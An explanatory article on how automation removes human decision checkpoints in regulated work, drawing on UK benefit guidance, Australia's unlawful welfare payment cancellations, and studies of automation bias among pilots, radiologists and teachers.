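# Over-reliance on automated outputs in regulated work and the loss of visible decision checkpoints

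## Decision points and checkpoints in regulated work

Over-reliance on automated outputs means accepting what a computer system produces without checking it closely enough to notice errors. It matters a great deal in regulated work, where a law or a supervisor prescribes the steps, the records or the people responsible. Benefits, insurance, credit, medicine and drug manufacture all work this way to some degree. The rules often require a person to judge the case before a payment stops, a lender turns down a mortgage or a batch of tablets leaves the factory. Automation can remove this step, or it can leave the person with little to do except agree.

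### A benefit claim from receipt to payment

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people whose disability or illness affects daily living or getting around. *ADM A1*, a chapter of the Department for Work and Pensions' guidance for benefit staff, covers how officials decide PIP claims. The claimant fills in a questionnaire about everyday activities. A health professional at an assessment provider decides whether to ask for more evidence, usually holds a consultation, and writes a report. The report goes to an official called a decision maker, who weighs the whole file, decides whether the claimant qualifies, records the decision and notifies the claimant.

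A decision point is a step in a workflow where more than one outcome is possible and someone or something settles which it will be. The claim has several, including the health professional's choice not to chase a hospital letter and the official's final award or refusal. The step called the "decision" may not be the one that settles the matter. DWP gives the example of Sandy, who claims Universal Credit as a single person and turns out to be living with a partner in full-time work. An official finds that the two are living together as a married couple, so the award ends. DWP classes the finding as a "determination" and the ending of the award as the "outcome decision". Sandy can appeal only against the outcome decision, even though the finding had already largely settled it.

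A checkpoint is a decision point at which a named person must examine a case and may change or stop the outcome. It is visible if the person doing it sees it as a separate step and it leaves a record that others can inspect. In benefit law, a decision becomes valid when the decision maker properly records it, though it has full effect only once the department notifies the claimant. If an official changes an earlier award and the claimant appeals, the tribunal works from the formal record and may find the decision defective if the record omits the basis for it.

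Many steps need no checkpoint because they involve no judgement. When an uprating order changes benefit rates, for example, awards change with them and no official has to replace the earlier decision.

Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of the case. Where legislation gives a decision maker discretion, the department expects reasonable and unbiased judgement. But much of the judgement in benefit work is not discretion. If two doctors disagree about a claimant, the official has to work out which opinion is more likely to be correct, rather than choose freely between them. Exercising discretion and weighing evidence both require someone to think about the particular case, so a checkpoint can matter even where the law leaves no choice about the result.

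Sign-off is the formal approval of an output, whether or not the approver examined the case. An official who reads a file for forty minutes before pressing "approve" has signed off, and so has one who approves sixty files in a morning without opening any.

### Why the rules put a person there

The oldest reason for decision points is that general rules fit individual cases badly, so someone has to decide how they apply. DWP requires its decision makers to consider all the evidence and apply the law to the facts of each case. Social Security Scotland, which runs the devolved Scottish benefits, goes further in its *Principles of decision making*. It counts a decision based on a misunderstanding of the rules as unreasonable, even if someone who understood them could have reached the same outcome. If that is right, a correct outcome isn't enough to show that a decision was proper, because the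 reasoning must also be sound.

Checkpoints also separate duties. In most benefit work one official may both gather the information and decide, but the department lists areas where different staff must always do the two jobs: allocating National Insurance numbers, deciding whether people live together as a couple, investigating fraud, replacing a means of payment, and handling claims from relatives. The stated reason is business and system security. An employee who controls both the evidence and the decision could invent a claimant and pay them.

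The related "four-eyes principle" requires more than one person to check a high-stakes decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes it for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings. The reviewers are supposed to work independently, but they are less independent if they start from the same automated recommendation than if they start from the case file. An organisation that only counts reviewers will not notice the difference.

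Checkpoints also help people catch mistakes in time. A claimant can get a wrong decision revised or overturned on appeal, but may go without the money in the meantime. The EDPS's earlier *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes the period while a system is running as the critical window, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. This protection is limited. In its checklist, the EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is faulty by design and should not go into production until it is fixed.

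Finally, a checkpoint establishes who is accountable for the result. In law, the Secretary of State decides benefit claims. The Court of Appeal accepted in the 1943 *Carltona* case that ministers cannot make every decision personally, so trained officials decide on the minister's behalf. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* later extended this idea to machines, allowing a benefit decision to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

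Under that section, an officer can be responsible for the computer without having judged the claim or even heard of the claimant. This doesn't necessarily allow the DWP to automate whatever it likes. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, raises the possibility that too little human oversight of such systems amounts to unlawful delegation, or to an unlawful "fettering" of discretion, meaning that an authority commits itself in advance and stops weighing cases. The DWP has also not always described itself as using the power. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the DWP maintained at the time that it automated only rules-based processing steps and that these did not take the place of decisions. JUSTICE replied that the automation was still leading to significant errors in decisions in many cases.

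### Four stages that software can take over

The DWP's answer to JUSTICE relies on a distinction between processing and deciding. How firm that distinction is depends on what happens before the decision. The usual way of dividing up the work comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who proposed four classes of function that a machine can perform in automation generally. The right-hand column below illustrates what software could do with a disability claim. It does not describe the systems the DWP runs.

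| Stage | In the claim | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting the questionnaire, medical evidence and attendance record | Pull data from other systems; log a missed appointment |
| Analysing information | Working out what the evidence shows about the claimant | Score the answers; summarise the medical report |
| Selecting a decision | Awarding or refusing, and at what rate | Recommend a refusal, or refuse |
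| Carrying it out | Notifying the claimant; paying or stopping payment | Send the letter; release the money |

Each stage can have its own degree of automation. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, extend the scheme from cockpits and control rooms to office processes. They count a process as automated if a machine performs at least one task or controls at least one link between two tasks. The links are easy to overlook. An official who passed a file on by hand had a chance to notice something odd about it, and automatic routing removes that chance even though it changes none of the tasks in the official's job description.

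An organisation may automate the gathering and analysis but leave the selection to a human, on the ground that a person must decide. Even then, an error in the automated steps can determine a choice that is formally the person's. Suppose a claimant phones to cancel a medical consultation, but the booking software fails to record the call. Under the DWP's rules, a PIP claim fails if the claimant misses a consultation without good reason, but nobody can miss an appointment that has already been cancelled, and officials should look into any sign that the claimant got in touch beforehand. The decision maker receives a file with the entry "did not attend, no contact" and a draft refusal, so there is no sign to look into. The official applies the rule correctly to the facts on the screen and wrongly refuses the claim.

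The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that what a system shows its user often already contains a series of intermediate steps and decisions. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which such recommendations influence people's decisions, and suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system, organisations should treat the system as though it ran on its own. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This may indicate over-reliance, though careful officers using a good tool would also agree with it often.

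A fair objection is that decision makers have always relied on other people's earlier work. The official who decides a PIP claim relies on a health professional's report, but nobody concludes that the health professional decides the claim, because influence is not the same as control. Automated outputs may differ from such reports in what the official can do when in doubt. DWP allows decision makers to reject a medical opinion if other evidence weighs strongly against it, and a decision maker who is unhappy with an assessment can have an adviser take it up with the health professional. An official facing a risk score may have no one to ask. The selection stage can therefore remain a real decision after the earlier stages are automated, provided the official can examine the evidence behind the output and has some way of questioning it.

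In the 2025 workshop paper *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that designers often automate a human decision when they meant to support it. When a system performs both the analysis and the selection, the person starts from the answer and reasons backwards to see whether it makes sense. As an alternative, they describe software that lays out evidence for and against each possibility without recommending any. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment of their own, but it identifies a design choice that the phrase "a human makes the final decision" doesn't specify.

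### Three places to put an overseer

"Human oversight" of a system can mean quite different jobs. One is to approve each case before anything happens. Another is to watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong. A third is to look only at totals and samples, such as the monthly refusal rate or a batch of past decisions.

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission named different forms of human oversight. According to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group defined "human-in-the-loop" as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". With a "human-on-the-loop", a person takes part in the design and monitors the system in operation. Under the first definition, a person may be able to intervene in every case but examine none, so having a human in the loop does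 not by itself create a checkpoint.

A person monitoring a system is a checkpoint only for the cases that get their attention. If software chooses which cases to flag, the flagging is itself a decision point, and every unflagged case goes through without human judgement. But a monitor can have wider power than someone approving claims one at a time usually has. The EDPS lists a "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal.

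Aggregate review usually comes too late to help the person affected by a decision. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. At that rate, auditors never read 90% of decisions, and they usually read the rest after they have taken effect. But aggregate review can reveal patterns that an official approving one case at a time can't see, such as a doubling of refusals in one town. Holmberg and colleagues accept that fully automated systems need oversight, though not at each decision, which seems reasonable for low-stakes work. The problem arises when an organisation describes aggregate review as though a person had considered each case.

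A job title doesn't show whether someone can change an automated decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them from doing so. Where overrides were prohibited, an adviser's review was not a decision checkpoint, however carefully they read the file.

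### When the reviewer agrees

Even a reviewer with time, evidence and authority may go along with a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on a wrong output, as when an official follows a system's recommendation to refuse a claim despite a doctor's letter in the file that contradicts it. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an official pays a claim with an obvious inconsistency because no warning appeared. The EDPS considers that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process has in effect become automated. This makes a checkpoint hard to define, because the process can become automated in this way while the screens, job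 titles and signatures stay the same.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a person who agreed with an automated recommendation actually checked it. Suppose a benefits office reports that its staff approved ten thousand automated recommendations last year and overrode none. The system may have been excellent and the staff may have checked every case, or nobody may have checked anything. Either way, the log would contain the same ten thousand approvals, each with a name and a time, and the office could truthfully state that a person had approved every claim. It would need other evidence to show that anyone had made a decision.

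## How automation removes a decision point

A log of approvals shows that someone was there to approve each case, but not whether they examined it. Automation can also remove the approval step altogether, so that nobody gets the chance to agree or disagree. This can happen without anyone deciding to remove it. For example, when a developer connects two screens, sets a time limit or sorts a queue by score, employees may no longer be asked a question they used to answer.

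### A loan application before and after automation

In an invented example, a nurse named Dana asks a small lender for £12,000 to buy a car. She started at her current hospital two months ago, after six years at another one. Under its policy, the lender may refuse applicants who have been in their job for less than six months.

Suppose Dana, a nurse, applies for a loan before the lender automates its process. A clerk types in her details and notices that a payslip is missing. When it still hasn't arrived two weeks later, he has to choose between ringing her, waiting longer and closing the file. He rings, and Dana sends it. An underwriter, who decides whether to lend, then reads the file, as she does every file. On her screen, she has to record whether Dana has been in her job for six months and, if not, whether the lender should refuse the loan. Dana hasn't, but the underwriter decides against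 refusing because moving between hospitals for better pay doesn't make a nurse a worse risk.

The lender then buys software that changes the process in three places.

| Step | Before | After | Decision that no longer has a place on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment details | Clerk enters the start date; underwriter decides whether a short time in the job matters | Clerk enters the start date; software refuses the loan | Should the lender refuse this applicant, given that it doesn't have to? |
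| Missing payslip | Clerk rings, waits or closes the file | Software closes the file after 14 days | Is there a reason to keep the application open? |
| Choosing which files to read | Underwriter reads them all | Underwriter reads only those with a middling credit score | Does this file need a person to look at it? |

Any one of these changes could lose Dana the loan.

### An entry that triggers the outcome

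The clerk who types in Dana's start date thinks he is recording a fact. The software compares it with today's date, finds a gap of less than six months, marks the application as refused and sends the letter. It checks only how long Dana has been in the job. The policy used the word "may", so someone also had to decide whether that was a good enough reason to turn her down.

Automation can remove a decision point without anyone changing the policy. A developer who asks what a lender does with applicants in new jobs may hear "we turn them down", which is true of most of them, and write code that rejects them all.

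The clerk has no reason to object. His screen looks the same as before, and he never had the authority to grant or refuse a loan. But his typing mistakes now matter more. If he enters the wrong year for a start date, the underwriter who might have noticed that it didn't match the payslips never sees the file.

### A default that settles the case

Every waiting file needs a default outcome for when nobody acts. Dana is working nights and misses the email about her payslip, so on the fourteenth day her file closes. The lender hasn't refused her, and she may not appear in its refusal figures.

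Thresholds also remove a decision point. An insurer might pay every claim under £500, and a lender might refuse everyone whose debts exceed 45% of their income. Somebody chose each figure once, before seeing any of the thousands of cases it would apply to.

When an organisation defends a default by pointing out that staff can intervene, it assumes they have a reason to look at the case. The clerk could open Dana's file on day thirteen and extend the deadline, but he has no reason to if the software doesn't list the files that are about to close. Even bulk approval, in which one click settles a list of cases, at least puts the list in front of somebody.

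The default also determines who is harmed when a clerk is too busy to act. Under the new default, Dana loses her car, whereas the lender would just have an untidy system if files stayed open until a clerk closed them.

### Cases that never reach a person

Suppose the lender gets 1,000 applications a month. The software approves the 600 with the highest credit scores, refuses the 250 with the lowest and sends the other 150 to the underwriter. She reads all 150 carefully and often disagrees with the score. The lender can truthfully say that every application referred to her gets a full human review.

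If a new job counts as a risk in the score, Dana may be among the 250. The underwriter can't correct the mistake, however good she is, because she never sees it. She also can't learn that the score is unfair to nurses, because she doesn't see the nurses it disadvantages most.

Ranking can remove a decision point even without a cut-off. If an underwriter has time for only 100 of her 150 loan files and reads them from the highest score down, the last 50 wait. If a rule also closes any file after a fixed time, the applicants at the bottom do not get loans, without anyone reading their files, although neither the ranking nor the time limit was meant to refuse anyone.

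A real bank lost customers' requests in a simpler way. Prihartono (2026), in *ASIC Watch*, a column on Australian financial regulation, describes a Federal Court case about Westpac's online process for customers seeking hardship relief from loan repayments. Australian law gives lenders 21 days to respond. Because of a flaw in the process, 229 customers got a late answer or none, and some had their debt sold to collectors or a black mark put on their credit file. The court ordered Westpac to pay A$26 million, and the judge called its conduct "grossly negligent". Westpac's process failed to capture and pass on requests, unlike a filter that rejects them as designed. But the effect on a customer whose request went nowhere was much the same, because no employee had considered whether they should get relief.

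### Australia's job-seeker penalties

The best-documented case of a lost decision point is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that pursued welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019 for debts an algorithm had calculated wrongly. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion from hundreds of thousands of people with little to no human oversight. A royal commission linked at least three suicides to it. A further A$475 million settlement, subject to court approval, would bring the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

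The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the commission's conclusion that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The commission also blamed careless design and the suppression of concerns. Having an official review each debt might not have helped much if the official had trusted the same faulty calculation.

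The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, is a separate system. It penalises people on income support who don't meet the requirements they have in return, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and the agency Services Australia runs the payments. Outside employment services providers deal with most job seekers directly and record when they miss a requirement.

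Someone who misses an appointment without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting their requirements, and if so they enter the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person must go four weeks without it and then apply again. Most single job seekers and couples live on between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight each, while one estimate that the Ombudsman uses puts the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

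Before cancelling a payment, a Services Australia officer had to decide whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse for their failure. If the officer found none, they recorded the failure on the computer, and the software cancelled the payment at once.

Until April 2022 this arrangement followed the wording of the law. Under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the Secretary of the department, for whom the officers acted, "must" impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Once the officer had settled those two points, there was nothing left to decide. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". Cancellation still required persistent failure and the lack of a reasonable excuse, but the officer now also had to consider whether it was the right response for that person. The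 explanatory memorandum, which explains a bill to Parliament, gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Before 8 April, recording a failure was the last judgement the law required of an officer. Parliament then required a further judgement from that date, but nobody changed the software to include it, so the same entry now skipped a decision. Automation didn't take this judgement over from officers, because they hadn't been making it before. Like the clerk in Dana's case, they entered a finding and the software returned an outcome.

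The Ombudsman faulted both the software, which cancelled payments without a step for officers to exercise discretion, and the officers, who never considered whether to cancel. Adding a button to the screen wouldn't have been enough if officers didn't know they had a choice.

### What the missing decision was worth

Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations under this section, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service around that time. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

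Some of the 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled might have lost them even if a careful officer had decided their case. DEWR later reviewed all the cases, intending to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds. This is a rough guide at best, since the reviewers were working from old files and also looked for evidence that the person had lost out. But it suggests that a decision by an officer would often have changed the result.

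Officers still decided whether to uphold alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone. Services Australia investigated 18,170 of these over the same period and overturned 27% after talking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up on the wrong day. The results show how often the file lacked a fact that changed the outcome, but not how officers would have used the wider discretion, because the conversations were about excuses.

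Payments to people in the Penalty Zone could be suspended automatically as soon as a provider recorded a failure, and the conversation about it came afterwards. People in the earlier zones had five business days to give a reason first. If every one of the Penalty Zone failures led to a suspension, close to 5,000 suspensions were based on failures that an officer later rejected. The Ombudsman called this "effectively a default process" and recommended giving everyone the five days. That would keep the software in place and change only what happens before anyone looks at the case.

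### Why both agencies left the process alone

DEWR had drafted the amendment so that the law would more clearly support what staff already did. When someone offered a good excuse soon after losing a payment, officers restored the payment immediately. The department told the Ombudsman that it had neither envisaged nor made any change to its processes.

Within the department, the policy team assumed that the lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later explained that the lawyers had not designed the amendment to support automated decisions, although it would apply to one.

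Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, a year before the law changed, when it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said that it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes rather than change them, and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman saw no record of how Services Australia had reached that view, and no sign that it raised the matter again. The bill went to Parliament a month later.

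In the agencies' defence, the explanatory memorandum also said that no changes to processes were expected. But it described a power not to cancel whenever the penalty was "otherwise not the appropriate response", which is much broader than a power to reverse a cancellation quickly. Officials seem to have relied on what they meant the amendment to do and paid too little attention to its wording. Change control, the formal vetting of changes to a system, might not have helped either, because nobody was proposing to change the system. An organisation can end up in a similar position if it adopts a procedure that an AI system wrote and no one read closely.

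Software might lawfully have made the new decision. The Act allows the Secretary to use computer programs to make decisions, and according to the Ombudsman's guidance, the courts haven't settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. The cancellations failed because neither an officer nor a program had assessed whether cancelling was appropriate.

### Checks that shared the same assumption

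Both agencies had quality checks throughout this period. Before each release, DEWR tested its software against the "business rules", the department's own statement of what the system should do. Those rules still provided for automatic cancellation, so software that cancelled automatically would pass.

Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions. But its staff believed the cancellations were lawful, so the Ombudsman thought this check was unlikely to have flagged them. A separate team investigated cases of serious harm to customers for signs such as poor administration, but a case in which the officer had followed the official process wouldn't have shown any.

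Between 2020 and 2024, DEWR staff found several faults in the same computer system, including two that had kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long and together affected 1,165 job seekers. The repairs for those two caused a third fault, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people, and routine checks caught that as well. Testing could find where the software didn't follow the department's rules, but it was much less likely to reveal that the rules themselves conflicted with the law.

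An outside review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, eventually found that the software's logic didn't match the policy or the intent of the legislation. Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced.

### Ten months from warning to pause

The error came to light in September 2023, when external lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. The Robodebt royal commission had published its report two months earlier.

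DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request legal advice, and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, and the lawyers finalised their advice that September. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but thought the March draft gave it enough to act on. He considered that by continuing, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 36 people a month were losing their payments while the department decided what to do.

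It did not publicly announce the pause at the time. A note in a data release that November mentioned that cancellations had stopped, and the Secretary gave a fuller account to a Senate committee in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation.

The pause did not cover cancellations under section 42AM, a separate rule for people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to do so. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under this rule after 4 July. The department halted these cancellations on 24 September 2024.

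### Compensation and the return of cancellations

DEWR began contacting the people affected in June 2025. By 1 December, 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each, which is roughly four weeks of the basic payment. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to claim separately. The Ombudsman found the scheme unfair because people had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct a mistake the agencies had made. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that applied to the department.

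The government then set aside A$44 million to repair the framework, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare* (2026). Under the plan in DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a person will consider a job seeker's circumstances, including any risk of homelessness or family violence, before reducing or cancelling their payment for failing to meet obligations. The department also promised to remove automated decision-making "where required by law", so it could still automate other decisions.

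Cancellations under section 42AF(2), which are central to the case, are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Duggan (2026), said he expected them to return in the first quarter of 2027 with human involvement in key parts of the process. However, on 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted the four-week cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing work.

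Welfare groups objected. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, said the restored rules allow payments to be cancelled "without human oversight". Duggan's August statement had made the restart conditional on safeguards including system testing and better guidance for decision-makers, but it did not commit the department to having a person examine each of these cancellations.

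The restored rules could affect far more people than section 42AF(2). *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully*, a joint statement published by The Antipoverty Centre (2026), puts cancellations under these rules at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. Compensation has also widened. DEWR began sending batches of invitations to claim in October 2026, and *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (Cedar News, 2026) puts the number of people invited at more than 50,000.

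The 2022 amendments also required the Secretary to draw up a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people dealing with automated employment services. More than four years later, it is still a draft.

### When a decision point should go

Not every decision point is worth keeping. Automation is usually faster than an official, and it treats similar cases the same way. A claimant whose payment goes through overnight is better off than one who waits three weeks for someone to confirm an obvious entitlement. Staff who don't have to check arithmetic can spend more time on the cases that need thought.

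People also make bad decisions, and any proposal to put a person back into the process has to account for them. The Australian framework had plenty. Providers had recorded the failures that Services Australia overturned. When DEWR reviewed other non-compliance reports from providers, it removed nearly one in five. In early 2024 it also reviewed a set of interviews in which providers were supposed to check whether job seekers could cope with their requirements. In 54% of the interviews, the provider had not followed the correct procedure for updating the requirements of people who couldn't.

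Westpac's case supports the same conclusion. Prihartono presents it as a failure to automate a legal safeguard. A simple timer that alerted staff on day 15 would probably have helped those 229 customers more than another layer of approval.

The argument for automation is strongest for steps where a rule leaves nothing to judge, such as applying the yearly change in benefit rates or adding up demerits. If two competent officials get different answers from the same file, at least one has made a mistake. Removing the person from such a step loses little, provided that someone tests the software against the law. Without that testing, a coding error can affect everyone the rule applies to, rather than just the people on one careless official's caseload.

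Other steps leave room for two competent people to disagree. Legislation often marks these steps with words such as "may", "reasonable" and "appropriate". The Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion, which is cautious but sensible while the law is unsettled. In Dana's case, the lender has a practical reason to keep the underwriter's question even if no law requires it to make exceptions. Time in a job is a crude measure of risk, so the lender turns away good customers if it applies the rule to everybody.

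Consistency is a weaker argument here than it first appears, because cancelling the payment of everyone who reaches a third failure treats a person who came to the appointment a few hours late the same as a person who never came. Parliament had decided that such differences could matter. A department that thinks officers will use a discretion erratically can give them better guidance or ask Parliament to remove the discretion, but it isn't entitled to use software that omits a discretion the statute still gives them.

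Many steps are harder to classify because a mechanical rule depends on facts that require judgment. One example is the four-week cancellations that resumed in October 2026. A computer can count four weeks from the date of a notice, although DEWR's system counted from the wrong date and some people lost two days. But the rule also depends on whether the person received the notice and had a valid reason for not responding. Someone who doesn't respond for a month may have found a job and no longer need the money, so cancelling does little harm. They may also be in hospital, or have moved house and never seen the letter. The software records the same lack of response in each case, so somebody has to find out the reason before the payment is cancelled.

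## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Suppose an officer had to read the file before every four-week cancellation, with enough time and full authority to stop the penalty. This would protect job seekers only if the officer noticed when the software was wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct. Psychologists have been measuring it, or something close to it, since the early 1990s, and their results vary widely with the reviewer and the task.

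### An engine fire in a simulator

Much of the early research took place in aircraft cockpits. Accident investigators had cited improper checklist use as a factor in several crashes, and an electronic checklist that tracked skipped items looked like a remedy. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) tested pilots with a simulated engine fire. Of those with an automated checklist, 75% followed its wrong advice about which engine to shut down, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

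Of the pilots using the automated checklist, 75% made the mistake, compared with 25% of those working without automation, so the checklist explains a difference of 50 percentage points. An experiment that reports only how often people follow wrong advice will exaggerate the effect of automation, because some people would have made the mistake anyway.

A stricter method is to ask people for their own answer, show them the advice, and count how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measures automation bias this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare groups from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public on an identification task, and found automation bias of about 4% in one group and 9% in the other.

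These figures are far lower than the one from the cockpit, which may be partly because of the order of events. Someone who has already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it, but a benefits official who opens a file and finds a draft refusal at the top has not yet formed a view to compare it with.

### Where attention goes

The best-known explanation comes from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who argued that commission and omission errors both result from how people allocate attention. People have limited attention and direct it where they expect to need it, so if a system is usually right, they look less at the evidence behind its outputs. They then miss both the doctor's letter that contradicts a recommended refusal and the inconsistency in a claim that the software didn't flag.

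On this account, automation bias has causes other than laziness. An official with several tasks has to neglect something, and it makes sense to neglect the one that a machine already seems to be handling. But people sometimes accept wrong advice even after looking at the evidence. In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey discussed, participants called up the readings that contradicted the advice and still followed it.

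Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish "weak" from "strong" automation bias. In the weak kind, a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong kind, the person knows about the evidence and still follows the system. Making officials open every document might reduce the weak kind, but it would do little for an official who has read a doctor's letter that contradicts the system and assumes the system is more likely to be right.

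### Doctors who received wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

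| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a detection rate. Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, rather than with no advice, so part of the drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. It also didn't use a real product, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The effect of the unusually high error rate is harder to judge. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time should make people suspicious, so radiologists might follow a more accurate one even more readily.

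*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The second figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Still, the study shows that deference is hard to get rid of because reviewers who ignored every recommendation to avoid the bad ones would also lose a great deal of help from the good ones.

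Language models appear to produce the same bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model to help with diagnoses tended to defer to it even when it was wrong. Most trials of such models have given doctors written cases, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. That study also reported a sign of overreliance.

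A language model's fluent, confident defense of a wrong diagnosis may well be more persuasive than a wrong number on a scale from older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Teachers who checked an AI grader

Radiologists can miss an error because mammograms are difficult to read. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested what happens when the error is easy to find. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, while others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2.

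The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the correct one.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague were about 1.4 points off the right grade. The AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for teacher differences such as age and experience. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

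Most of the error also appeared when teachers thought they were correcting a colleague. Leaving the 5 untouched would have put them 3 points off, and on average they corrected only about half of that. With generous grades they did worse, ending up 1.9 points away. Psychologists call this pull towards a number people have already seen "anchoring". The result suggests that an official who starts from a human colleague's draft refusal also needs to be careful, and that replacing the colleague with software makes an existing problem somewhat worse.

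It's less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as more able. But teachers in their study rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both situations, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

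The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The comparisons between groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that an organisation can solve the problem by choosing reviewers who are comfortable with computers.

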